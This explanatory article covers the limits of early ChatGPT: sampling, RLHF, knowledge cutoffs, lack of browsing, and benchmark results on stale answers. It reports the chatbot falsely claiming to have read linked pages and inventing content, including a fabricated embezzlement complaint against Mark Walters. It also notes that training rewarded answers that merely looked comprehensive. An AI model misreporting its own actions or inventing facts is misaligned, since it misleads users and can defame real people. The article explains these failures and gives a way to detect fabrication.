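# Limits of GPT-3.5-era chatbots: no internet access, knowledge cutoffs and made-up answers

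## How the first ChatGPT was built and what it could not do

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in ordinary prose. The American company OpenAI released it free of charge on 30 November 2022, and Fox News reported that it had 100 million monthly users by January. It ran on a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family of large language models, which write by predicting which words come next. ChatGPT has since run on many newer models. The 2022 version could not search the web or open links, had little information about anything after 2021, and often gave false answers in the same assured tone as true ones.

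In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a research preview, meant to gather users' feedback and expose the system's strengths and weaknesses. It also listed known faults, starting with false answers. The way the model produces a sentence helps explain why OpenAI knew about that fault but could not remove it.

### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text in units called tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives an average of about four characters per token in English, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program then draws one token at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often, a step researchers call "sampling". It adds that token to the end of the text and repeats the computation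 on the longer text. A 300-word answer takes about 400 rounds.

For example, someone might ask when the public library opened in Westerbrook, an imaginary town, and the reply so far might be "The Westerbrook public library opened in". If the model gives 1908 a probability of 50%, 1912 a probability of 40% and 1921 a probability of 10%, and the true year is 1921, the program will draw a wrong year nine times in ten. It uses only these probabilities, which reflect patterns in the text the model learned from, and does not check the years against a record of the opening. The finished sentence reads the same whichever year is drawn, so a reader who sees "opened in 1908" cannot tell whether the model gave that year a probability of 50% or 99%.

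A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favours the likeliest tokens when it draws the next one. The program raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while higher values shift probability towards less likely tokens. Lower values make the likeliest token more probable, and as the temperature approaches zero the program picks it every time.

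| Continuation | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1908 (false) | 60% | 50% | 43% |
| 1912 (false) | 38% | 40% | 38% |
| 1921 (true) | 2% | 10% | 19% |

A low temperature makes the output more predictable, and also more accurate when the likeliest continuation is true. In the Westerbrook case, it makes the output less accurate. At 0.5 the program almost never gives the true year, and near zero it gives the same wrong year every time, so getting the same answer twice is little evidence that the answer is right.

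Choosing the next word at random does no harm in much ordinary writing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which can continue with "right", "around" or "back". All three are good English, and this variety is one reason the same question can get different answers. But when the next words are a date, only one continuation is right. OpenAI told users in a note on accuracy in its *Privacy policy* (2023) that the likeliest next words "may not be the most factually accurate".

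### Three stages of training

The probabilities come from training, which OpenAI carried out in three stages. The first was pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities in future. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) explains that a model learns grammar, many facts about the world and some ability to reason this way, along with the biases of the text. The facts end up in the parameters, and the model has no stored documents to consult later.

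Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and is awkward to talk to. OpenAI gives the example of asking the base version of GPT-4, a later model, to write a story about a princess. It usually does not write one, because it continues the request as it would any other text, and a story is only one possible continuation.

To turn such a model into an assistant, OpenAI next fine-tuned it on conversations. Human trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages, and could use a model's suggestions when writing the assistant's replies. OpenAI mixed these dialogues with examples from InstructGPT, a slightly older model that it had trained to follow written instructions. The model was still learning to imitate text, but the text now consisted of helpful replies to questions, so it learned to respond in that style.

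OpenAI then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It randomly picked messages the chatbot had written in conversations with trainers, generated several alternatives to each and had trainers rank them by quality. It used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a number estimating how much the trainers would have liked the answer. OpenAI then had the chatbot write new answers, scored them with the reward model and adjusted the chatbot to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. It repeated this process several times.

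OpenAI did not give the size of ChatGPT's training sets in the post, but it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how InstructGPT was trained, with a team of about 40 contractors, some 13,000 prompts for the demonstrations and 33,000 for the rankings, and four to nine answers to rank for each prompt. Any two of the contractors who produced the training data agreed on the better of two answers about 73% of the time. Reward models tested on contractors whose rankings they had not been trained on predicted the preferred answer about 70% of the time, nearly as often as two contractors agreed with each other.

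The training rewarded answers that people preferred, so truth counted only as far as the people ranking the answers noticed it and gave it weight. The contractors' instructions mentioned truthfulness, but when the aims of the training conflicted, helpfulness to the user came first. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

Even so, the training reduced false statements. When the prompt supplied the facts, as in a request for a summary, InstructGPT models added invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, their base model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. But people can prefer a model's answers without those answers being more truthful. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors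 preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, yet the small model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size.

### What OpenAI admitted at launch

The first limitation listed in the launch post is that ChatGPT gives "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical" answers. OpenAI gave three reasons why it found these hard to prevent.

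One reason made-up answers were hard to prevent was that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". The reward model that scored the answers was itself a language model and could not look up facts. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest model it scored. If the people whose rankings trained the reward model did not check dates, a false date in a fluent, well-organised answer might not lower its score.

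Training the model to be more cautious could reduce made-up answers, but OpenAI reported that it also made the model decline questions it could have answered correctly. In the Westerbrook example, a rule that made the model decline whenever its most likely year had a probability below 60% would have stopped the false date. It would also have blocked every correct answer to which the model gave a probability of 55%. Such a rule blocks more correct answers when the model's probabilities poorly separate what it has learned from what it has not.

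The remaining reason was that trainers wrote example conversations from their own knowledge, while the ideal reply depends on what the model has learned. An example can therefore train the model to generate claims that it has no basis for.

OpenAI also noted that small changes in wording could affect the answer. The model could say it did not know the answer to a question, then answer correctly when the question was phrased slightly differently. Its "I don't know" was therefore generated text like any other and could be just as wrong. OpenAI also conceded that the model was wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. This is direct evidence that the rankings rewarded appearance. When a question was ambiguous, the model usually guessed the meaning when it should have asked. It also sometimes complied with harmful requests or showed bias. OpenAI had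 added a separate filter to address this, but expected the filter to make mistakes too.

The post also included an example of progress. Asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then described the visit while making clear that it was imaginary. However, OpenAI chose the example, and a false premise about an obscure person would have been a harder test, since Columbus's dates appear in so many texts.

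Most researchers and journalists call a model's inventions "hallucinations". Critics object that a language model perceives nothing and produces its false sentences by the same process as its true ones. Some of them prefer "confabulation", a psychiatric term for filling gaps in memory with invented detail, and some philosophers prefer "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk produced without concern for its truth. "Fabrication" means a specific false statement that a model invents and presents as fact, and using the word doesn't imply any theory of how the model works.

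### Three limits that users ran together

Ordinary users were more likely to see a help page than a launch post. In *What is ChatGPT?*, OpenAI addressed whether people could trust the chatbot to tell the truth. It said the chatbot was not connected to the internet, could "occasionally produce incorrect answers", and had limited knowledge of the world after 2021. It recommended checking the answers and reporting incorrect ones with the "Thumbs Down" button. Fox News quoted the same sentences in June 2023, so the wording dates from the GPT-3.5 period, and OpenAI still had them online in 2026.

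The page gave no figure for "occasionally". Users could mark down only the errors they noticed, which limited the button's usefulness because people tend to ask about things they do not already know. Still, in February 2023 OpenAI called user feedback invaluable for reducing the system's faults, including "making things up".

Users often treated several separate problems as one. In an early 2023 thread on OpenAI's forum titled *Knowledge cutoff date of September 2021*, one person asked both whether OpenAI would update the data and whether it would connect the model to the internet. Another had asked about the iPhone 14 and concluded that "the database" stopped in September 2021; this user paid for a subscription and had expected more current information. The press was no clearer. Fox News told its readers that ChatGPT ran on GPT-4, "meaning it's not connected to the internet", as though the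 model's version determined whether it had internet access.

A model needs separate software to access the web. That software has to take an address, download the page and put its text in the prompt, and the ChatGPT of 2022 had no such software. ChatGPT also had a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contained little or nothing. A web connection does not change that date. Finally, ChatGPT had no reliable signal that it lacked an answer. Neither a web connection nor newer data removes this limit, because a model lacks some facts from before its cutoff as well as after it. The Westerbrook library opened in 1921, a century before September 2021, and the model in the example still could not reliably give the year.

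A language model always generates a next token, so it can produce an answer even when it lacks the information. The word "database" hid this, because a database with no entry for a question returns nothing, and the user can see that.

*Let's have a chat! A Conversation with ChatGPT* (2023) reproduces an answer that shows all of these limits. In February 2023, earthquakes killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey. ChatGPT cited its cutoff of September 2021, then stated that "there had not been any significant earthquakes in Turkey in 2023". A web search or newer training data would have corrected the answer, but the model could have avoided the error without either, because the cutoff it cited meant that it could not know about events in 2023.

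ChatGPT did acknowledge its cutoff in June 2023, when Fox News asked about the loss of the Titan submersible and the charges against Hunter Biden. It answered that it had no knowledge of events after September 2021. OpenAI may have changed the model between February and June, so the two answers are not a controlled comparison. But they suggest that ChatGPT had some ability to decline such questions and did so inconsistently, which fits OpenAI's remark about phrasing.

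By 2026, web search tools were on by default for all models, according to OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*. Without these tools, answers still depend on training data that ends at a cutoff. OpenAI also warns users there not to treat a confident tone as a sign of reliability, because the model may express high confidence in a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* of August 2026 repeats word for word the 2023 warning that the most likely next words may not be the most accurate ones, although OpenAI has rewritten the advice on corrections that follows it.

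## Summaries of web pages that ChatGPT could not open

In early 2023 many people pasted a web address into ChatGPT and asked for a summary of the page. They often got one, although ChatGPT could not open links. In *ChatGPT couldn’t access the internet*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) gave the example of a Microsoft page listing the Intel processors that Windows 11 supports. When someone asked ChatGPT which processors were on that page, it produced a list, as though it had read the page.

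### Four invented addresses

To show that ChatGPT wrote such answers without opening the page, Willison asked it to summarize four nonexistent pages on the technology news site Ars Technica. Each made-up address contained a date and a headline about the singer Taylor Swift.

| Headline in the address | Date in the address | ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift is secretly a panda | March 2023 | Declined, because the article was fictional |
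| Taylor Swift discovers new breed of panda | March 2023 | Declined, because the article was fictitious and perhaps satire |
| Taylor Swift argues for science education | March 2023 | Declined, because the event lay in the future |
| Taylor Swift argues for science education | March 2021 | Gave a full summary |

The summary described a tweet in which Swift supported science education during a science teachers' conference. According to the summary, she had also backed the 2017 March for Science and criticised politicians for denying climate change. ChatGPT invented everything except the headline, which Willison had made up.

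The last two addresses differed only in the year. A program that tried to open them would have failed the same way both times, so the different replies must have come from the text of the addresses. ChatGPT treated March 2023 as a future date because its training data ended in 2021.

News sites often build an address from the date and the headline. The address here included the outlet, the month, the person and her opinion. The model continued the request with likely words, and a few sentences on the value of science education would suit almost any article with that headline. With a real address, such a guess would often be roughly right, since most articles match their headlines, and a user who had only skimmed the page might notice nothing wrong. Willison also suggested trying the same made-up headline, about Nickelback fans demanding refunds, in addresses for *The New York Times* and *The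 Onion*, a satirical paper. The site's name alone changed the style of the invented article.

The refusals strengthened the illusion that ChatGPT could open links. If it had summarised the panda story too, users would have seen at once that it was making things up. Instead it turned down the absurd headlines and gave the kind of reason that someone who had read the page might give, although the headline alone is enough to judge that a story about a secret panda is false. It did not mention a missing page or its lack of internet access. A user could easily conclude that it had opened the first two pages and found nonsense, and that the fourth page must therefore be real. Even Willison, who had used ChatGPT since its launch, briefly wondered after the first two refusals whether OpenAI had added the ability to open links.

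The first refusal also included the claim that ChatGPT could not generate fictional content, which the fourth reply disproved.

Willison then pasted a link to a Google document that anyone with the link could open. ChatGPT correctly replied that it could not access the document, but it asked him to supply the text or a "publicly accessible link". Only pasting the text would have worked, because ChatGPT could not open public links either. Someone who tried to supply a public link might have made a private document public without enabling ChatGPT to read it.

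GPT-4, which came out that same month, did somewhat better. It declined to list the processors on the Microsoft page, explaining that it could not access live websites. Yet when Willison gave it the invented address from 2021, it summarised an opinion article that Swift had supposedly written for Ars Technica. The older model had described a report about a tweet for the same address. Willison could find no pattern in when GPT-4 refused and when it made up an answer. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could fetch stored copies of pages from a search index, replied that the article was not available and offered information about Swift from other sources.

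### The invented complaint in Walters v. OpenAI

Less than two months after Willison's post, a ChatGPT summary of a page it could not open falsely accused a real person. On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), an American gun-rights group, sued Washington state's attorney general, Robert Ferguson, over his office's investigation of the group. Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun-rights news site AmmoLand and sat on SAF's board, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint that opened the lawsuit. ChatGPT told him that SAF's founder was suing Mark Walters for embezzlement. Walters, a friend of Riehl's, hosts nationally syndicated radio shows on gun rights. That June he sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia court. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025), this was apparently the first defamation suit over a chatbot's output.

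OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the most detailed account of the conversation, following the chat logs row by row, though it is a defendant's argument and stresses what helps OpenAI. Walters's *Complaint* (2023) reproduces ChatGPT's false statements in full. It dates the chat to 4 May, while later briefs from both sides give 3 May. *First (?) Libel-by-AI (ChatGPT) Lawsuit Filed* (2023), by the law professor Eugene Volokh, wrongly assumed that Riehl had used an add-on that let ChatGPT read PDF files. According to OpenAI, Riehl was using GPT-3.5 Turbo with no connection to the internet.

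In the first of two conversations with ChatGPT that day, Riehl pasted in sections of the real complaint and asked for a summary of its factual allegations. ChatGPT accurately described claims against the attorney general over his office's investigation of SAF. Riehl then closed that conversation and started another, in which the model no longer had access to the pasted sections.

In the second conversation, Riehl gave only the address of the complaint on SAF's website and asked for a bulleted list of the accusations against the defendant. One second later, ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet and could not read or retrieve documents. Riehl sent the address again, alone. ChatGPT apologised, said it had reviewed the document and described a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer of SAF. The summary did not mention the attorney general.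 Riehl then asked "can you read this" and gave the address a third time. ChatGPT answered that it could, and this time named the defendant as Mark Walters.

The address contained SAF's initials, the month and a file name indicating a complaint, but it did not mention Ferguson or the investigation. The address and Riehl's request for "accusations" suggested a lawsuit involving SAF, but not its subject. Embezzlement by an officer is a plausible subject for a lawsuit involving a non-profit. ChatGPT may have named Walters because texts mention him alongside SAF, for which he acted as a spokesperson, but this is a guess.

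ChatGPT added more detail with each further request. When Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, ChatGPT wrote one in legal language, stating that he had been SAF's treasurer and chief financial officer since at least 2012. When Riehl asked for the entire complaint, ChatGPT produced a long court filing in which Alan Gottlieb, SAF's founder, sued Walters for fraud and breach of duty. It alleged that Walters had taken more than $5 million and spent SAF's money on vacations, gifts and clothing. Walters had never held either post, and no such lawsuit existed. But the filing was correct that Gottlieb ran SAF and that Walters lived in Georgia, and these details made the false ones more believable.

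### How Riehl found the error

Riehl had a copy of the real complaint, so he could see that the summary did not match it. He searched online for embezzlement accusations against Walters and found none. The case number ChatGPT had given belonged to an unrelated case. He asked ChatGPT for news reports about the lawsuit, and it replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021 and that it had no information about such reports. He then called Gottlieb, who told him that the story was completely made up. The check took no more than an hour and a half, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary of the judgment.

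Riehl then asked ChatGPT why its answer had nothing to do with the document he had sent. It replied that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint by Gottlieb against Walters.

The two sides disagreed about whether Riehl had ever believed the accusation. OpenAI quoted his testimony that he knew immediately that the summary was "not accurate". In his *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Walters quoted the same testimony to argue that Riehl had found ChatGPT's statements "very convincing", had begun to suspect him and did not know the statements were false until he spoke to Gottlieb.

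Both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Riehl had at one point suspected that ChatGPT was describing a different lawsuit, which it had found in non-public files. He could know that the summary was wrong about the complaint in front of him and still wonder whether his friend had stolen money. Popular Science's *Radio host sues ChatGPT developer over allegedly libelous claims* quotes Riehl saying that he was struck by the level of detail, including names of people and organisations he knew, and that it made him question what he thought he knew about them.

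Riehl and Walters tried to reproduce the error the next day by entering Riehl's prompts word for word, and failed. OpenAI presented this as a sign that the error was momentary. But ChatGPT picks tokens partly at random. If these prompts produced the accusation one time in four, and each man tried once, there would be a 56% chance that neither saw it. Their failure therefore gives little information about how often ChatGPT invented such accusations, against Walters or anyone else.

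### The judgment of May 2025

Riehl had seen several warnings before he read the accusation. OpenAI's sign-up or log-in screen had displayed a notice that ChatGPT might generate incorrect information. He had accepted the terms of use in January 2023 and again on the day of the chat, when he bought a subscription. The terms included a warning that the output might not accurately reflect real people, places or facts, and advice to check it. A similar notice stayed below the text box throughout the conversation.

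Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 without a trial. She gave three independent reasons (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

She first found that the output was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as a statement of fact. Besides OpenAI's disclaimers, she relied on ChatGPT's replies to Riehl that it could not open the link and had no information about the period when SAF filed the complaint, which she counted as warnings. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from an American think tank, quotes the passage.

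Cason's next reason was that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to invent facts. Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for every mistaken output, however much care it had taken. She also held that Walters was a public figure on gun rights, so he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statements were false or was aware that they probably were. He had no evidence of that.

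The claim also failed because Walters could not recover any damages. He admitted in his deposition that the output had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can seek punitive damages. Volokh had written in June 2023 that the case would be hard to maintain because Walters had apparently not notified OpenAI or alleged a loss.

The ruling's treatment of disclaimers has the widest reach. Walters argued that a disclaimer should not excuse OpenAI, which he compared to a neighbourhood gossip who starts each story by admitting that it may not be true. Lyrissa Lidsky, a law professor whom Popular Science interviewed in 2023, had expected disclaimers not to protect AI companies. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thought the case too weak to settle much, but noted that if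 disclaimers like OpenAI's can defeat a defamation claim, there is little point in bringing such lawsuits.

The result also depended heavily on who read the accusation. Riehl had the real complaint, sat on SAF's board and knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional" answers. An employer looking into Walters would have had none of these advantages, only the disclaimers. Those would have been of limited help, because the notice below the text box was the same for every answer, including both the correct summary of the pasted text and the invented claim of embezzlement.

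The chatbot's first reply about the link was more specific, but ChatGPT contradicted it in the next reply. Riehl testified that he had not believed ChatGPT's statement that it had no internet access, because it also made convincing statements that it did. OpenAI treats the true statement as a warning to the user, but nothing in the conversation showed Riehl which of the conflicting statements was true.

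### Why a model's account of its own access is unreliable

Unlike a browser, ChatGPT in 2023 did not try to load linked pages, so it had no loading errors to report. Its statement that it could not open links was generated text, like its "I don't know", and nothing checked it against the software connected to the model. Whether the statement appeared depended on the wording of the conversation and on chance.

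The model also had little opportunity to learn what ChatGPT could do, because most of its pretraining data was older than the product. It probably learned to describe its limits mainly from fine-tuning and RLHF, which would explain why so many of the refusals that Willison and Riehl received contain the stock phrase "as an AI language model". A model can learn when such a phrase usually appears without learning a consistent rule about what it can open. The reply about the Google document fits this explanation, since it combined a correct refusal with a request for another link that would not have worked.

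Operators can give a model better information about its abilities by listing its tools in the system prompt, the instructions placed before the conversation. The model's statements about its abilities are still generated text, even with that list.

Follow-up questions do not solve the problem, because a chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers. Once ChatGPT had said it had reviewed the complaint, a made-up paragraph from it was a natural continuation. Riehl asked whether it could read the document, then for one paragraph, then for the full text, and later for an explanation. All four answers supported the false story. He exposed it by checking sources outside the chat: the real complaint, the court's case number and Gottlieb.

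In Riehl's first conversation, the model had the text of the complaint, so the most likely words for a summary came from it. In the second, the model had only a web address and Riehl's questions. Pasting in the text does not guarantee an accurate summary. InstructGPT sometimes added invented information even when the prompt supplied the facts, and OpenAI's expert in the Walters case acknowledged that language models can contradict the material they are given. But someone who has pasted in a document can at least check the summary against it.

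### Later models

A few weeks after Willison's post, OpenAI added an experimental browsing mode to ChatGPT. The screen showed when ChatGPT opened a page, which was better evidence than the chatbot's own statement that it had, because the display recorded an action by the browsing software. In August 2024 Willison added a note that his article no longer applied to ChatGPT, but warned that other tools might still behave as if they had read pages they could not open.

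ChatGPT users are less likely to encounter this problem now that web search is on by default. It can still occur when a developer runs a model without a browsing tool or a user turns search off, because the model then receives only the text of the URL. Willison's warning predates the models of 2025 and 2026 and included no error rate, so it is uncertain how often those models invent a page's contents when they can't open it.

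Willison's method still works as a test of any chatbot. The user takes an address that the chatbot seems to have read, adds a few words to it, checks in a browser that no page exists there, and asks the chatbot for a summary. If the chatbot describes an article at that address, it has made the article up.

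## Questions about events after the training data ended

OpenAI gave September 2021 as the knowledge cutoff of the first ChatGPT. According to the launch post, the underlying model finished training in early 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, 14 months after the cutoff. Some delay is unavoidable because a developer has to assemble the text before pretraining, then fine-tune and test the model. The gap keeps growing while the model is in use. It had reached 21 months when Fox News asked ChatGPT about the Titan submersible in June 2023. In January 2024, OpenAI released a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with the same cutoff, by then 28 months old.

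Developers could in principle keep training a finished model on new text, but training a large model again is expensive. Training on new data can also damage what the model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025, *LLMLagBench*).

If someone had asked ChatGPT in January 2023 how many football World Cups Argentina had won, its training data from 2021 would have led it to answer two. Argentina had won in 1978 and 1986, so two was the number given in accurate pages written before the cutoff. It was correct until 18 December 2022, when Argentina won its third.

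This is a stale answer. It used to be true, unlike a fabrication such as the opening date of the Westerbrook library. The two look alike, but a user can often spot the risk of a stale answer by asking whether the fact could have changed since the cutoff. Newer training data also reliably corrects stale answers if it covers the change well, but it may not prevent fabrications about an obscure library. Some wrong answers about recent events are fabrications too, as when ChatGPT stated that Turkey had had no significant earthquakes in 2023, a year that its data did not cover.

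Outdated facts can also appear in an otherwise correct answer. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a model's reply to the question of when Lionel Messi won his second World Cup. The model correctly objected that the question had a false premise, but added that Messi had never won a World Cup. The problem is harder to notice when a question does not seem to be about current events. Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. It relied on older, less protective American thresholds and did not mention that the European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024.

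### How often answers were out of date

Vu and colleagues wrote FreshQA, a set of 600 questions, to measure how well models handle changing facts. They sorted the questions by how often the answer changes and added a group with false premises. On 26 April 2023 they asked a range of models 500 of the questions, without web search, and graded the replies by hand. Under their strict rule, a reply counted as correct only if everything in it was accurate and current.

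| Type of question | Example | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | Which breed of dog was Elizabeth II famous for keeping? | 61.9% | 64.3% |
| Changes over several years | How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? | 16.0% | 4.0% |
| Changes within about a year | What is Brad Pitt's most recent film? | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| False premise | In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? (He was not allowed to play.) | 42.7% | 33.9% |

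The graders gave no credit for declining to answer, so these figures do not measure how often the models made false statements. GPT-4 declined to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions. ChatGPT declined only 16%, so it usually answered even when it had little chance of being right. The strict rule also rejected some correct answers that came with a warning. One model replied that the United Nations had 193 members as of September 2021, and got no credit because the reply left open whether the number was still current. Under a more lenient rule, graders judged only the main answer, and GPT-4's overall score rose from 28.6% to 46.4%.

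The cutoff explains much of the pattern in ChatGPT's errors. Among questions with valid premises, ChatGPT answered 63.1% correctly when the answer depended on knowledge from before 2022 and 7.7% when it depended on later knowledge. But ChatGPT also failed more than a third of the questions whose answers never change, and newer data alone would not have fixed all of those errors.

By 2026 models could answer most FreshQA questions from memory. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026), in *LiveNewsBench*, found that without search, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 74.3% correctly and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 72.2%. These scores are not strictly comparable with those from 2023 because the reference answers had changed since then. Scores probably rose mainly because the questions stay the same, many of the answers change slowly, and newer models were trained on data that contains those answers.

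LiveNewsBench, a successor to FreshQA, avoids this by replacing the questions every quarter. A program collects news articles about recent events, and a language model writes questions that require facts from several of them. For the first release, one of the researchers checked 200 questions about events in November and December 2025. Without search, Gemini 3 Pro answered 20.5% correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 21.5%. These scores include some good guesses. Several models correctly named the CIA as the agency behind a strike on a Venezuelan dock, apparently because the agency has a long history of covert operations abroad.

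### Why a cutoff is not a clean line

ChatGPT contained some information about events after September 2021. Vu and colleagues found in April 2023 that this included Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. OpenAI may have introduced the information during fine-tuning, since people wrote the example conversations after the pretraining data ended, but the company has not published enough about the training data to confirm that.

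A model's knowledge of the months just before its cutoff tends to be limited, because people keep writing about an event for years. By September 2021, people had had 32 months to write about an event from January 2019, but only one month to write about an event from August 2021. The model would therefore have fewer documents from which to learn about the later event.

New training data also contains old text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguished the cutoff a developer reports from the "effective" cutoff, the date of the version of a source that best matches a model's knowledge. To find it, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is the inverse of the probability the model gives to each token, averaged over the text as a geometric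 mean. For example, a model that gives every token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4. Low perplexity means that the text closely resembles what the model learned, so the month with the lowest average perplexity is the effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo were all trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, and their perplexity was lowest for versions from that month. RedPajama's training data included a March 2023 copy, yet its perplexity was lowest for versions from the middle of 2019. A model like this may give some facts from 2023 but describe a frequently revised subject as it stood in 2019.

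Cheng and colleagues searched the training data to find out why. Much of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies large parts of the web at intervals. A new Common Crawl release includes many old pages, and other websites host old copies of Wikipedia articles. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data dated from before 2023. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software missed many. For example, two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty differed only in their footnote numbers, and RedPajama's data contained one version of the article on the actor Adam Sandler ten times.

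Removing duplicates from training data can also make a model more out of date. The makers of the Pile deliberately included their 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When researchers trained Pythia on a version of the Pile without these repeats, the effective cutoff moved earlier, because older copies from Common Crawl made up a larger share of the Wikipedia text.

This method requires the probabilities that a model gives to existing text, which companies often do not provide. Pęzik and colleagues used ordinary questions instead. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news articles. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 1,713, all about events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have predicted reliably. They told each model to write "I don't know" when it could not answer, then used a statistical method to find the dates when the quality of the answers changed abruptly.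 They also recorded the cutoff each developer had published and the one its model gave when asked.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024 version) | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021 and April 2022 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 2024 | September 2021 or 2023 | June 2024 |
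| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |

Some models became worse in two steps. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 already did noticeably worse on questions about events after February 2023, nearly two years before its published cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the steps may reflect separate stages of training, though only the developers could confirm this.

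The models also differed in how often they declined to answer once their knowledge had run out. After its last measured change, GPT-3.5 Turbo declined 54% of the questions, while Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95%. Newer models do not always handle this better, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, declined only 32%.

Even when a model has learned about a change, it may answer with the older fact. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested 16 recent models on Vietnam's 2025 reform, which redrew the country's administrative map. When asked about places that the reform had merged into others, 12 of the models gave only the old answer at least 89% of the time. Many of these models showed knowledge of the reform when the question mentioned it. The old answer probably dominates because much more text describes the old map. An outdated answer is therefore weak evidence that the new fact is missing from the training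 data, and a user can sometimes get the current answer by mentioning the change.

### Why a model does not know the date

A language model has no clock. Its parameters don't change as people use it, and its only input is the text of the conversation. Unless that text includes the date, the model can only guess it from patterns in its training data.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this inference through grammar. They gave 13 base models phrases such as "In 1960 there", changing the year each time. They then compared the probability of a past-tense verb, such as "was", with that of a present or future one, such as "is" or "will". The first year for which the past tense was less likely served as the model's implied current year. It differed from the true end of the pretraining data by about ten months on average.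 In the models they studied in more detail, the ability to state a consistent current year when asked came later, from fine-tuning.

Most of a model's training data is older than the model, so it contains little evidence about the model's cutoff or abilities. Unless the developer supplies the cutoff date in fine-tuning or in the system prompt, the model may repeat one given for another model in its training data. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b and a Google model both gave September 2021 as their cutoff, which was years too early. After ChatGPT came out, a lot of text appeared on the web stating that a chatbot's knowledge ended in September 2021, and these models probably learned that date as the usual answer. Pęzik and colleagues offer another possible explanation for gpt-oss-120b's answer, that its training made it overly cautious about the extent of its knowledge.

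The cutoff dates developers state are only somewhat more reliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its stated cutoff. The release date is a firmer upper limit, as long as the developer does not change the model afterwards or add newer information to its system prompt.

Many operators put the current date in the system prompt. ChatGPT already had access to the date when Vu and colleagues tested the model in April 2023. A model that has the date and its training cutoff can calculate how much time has passed since its training data ended, and can warn the user or run a search.

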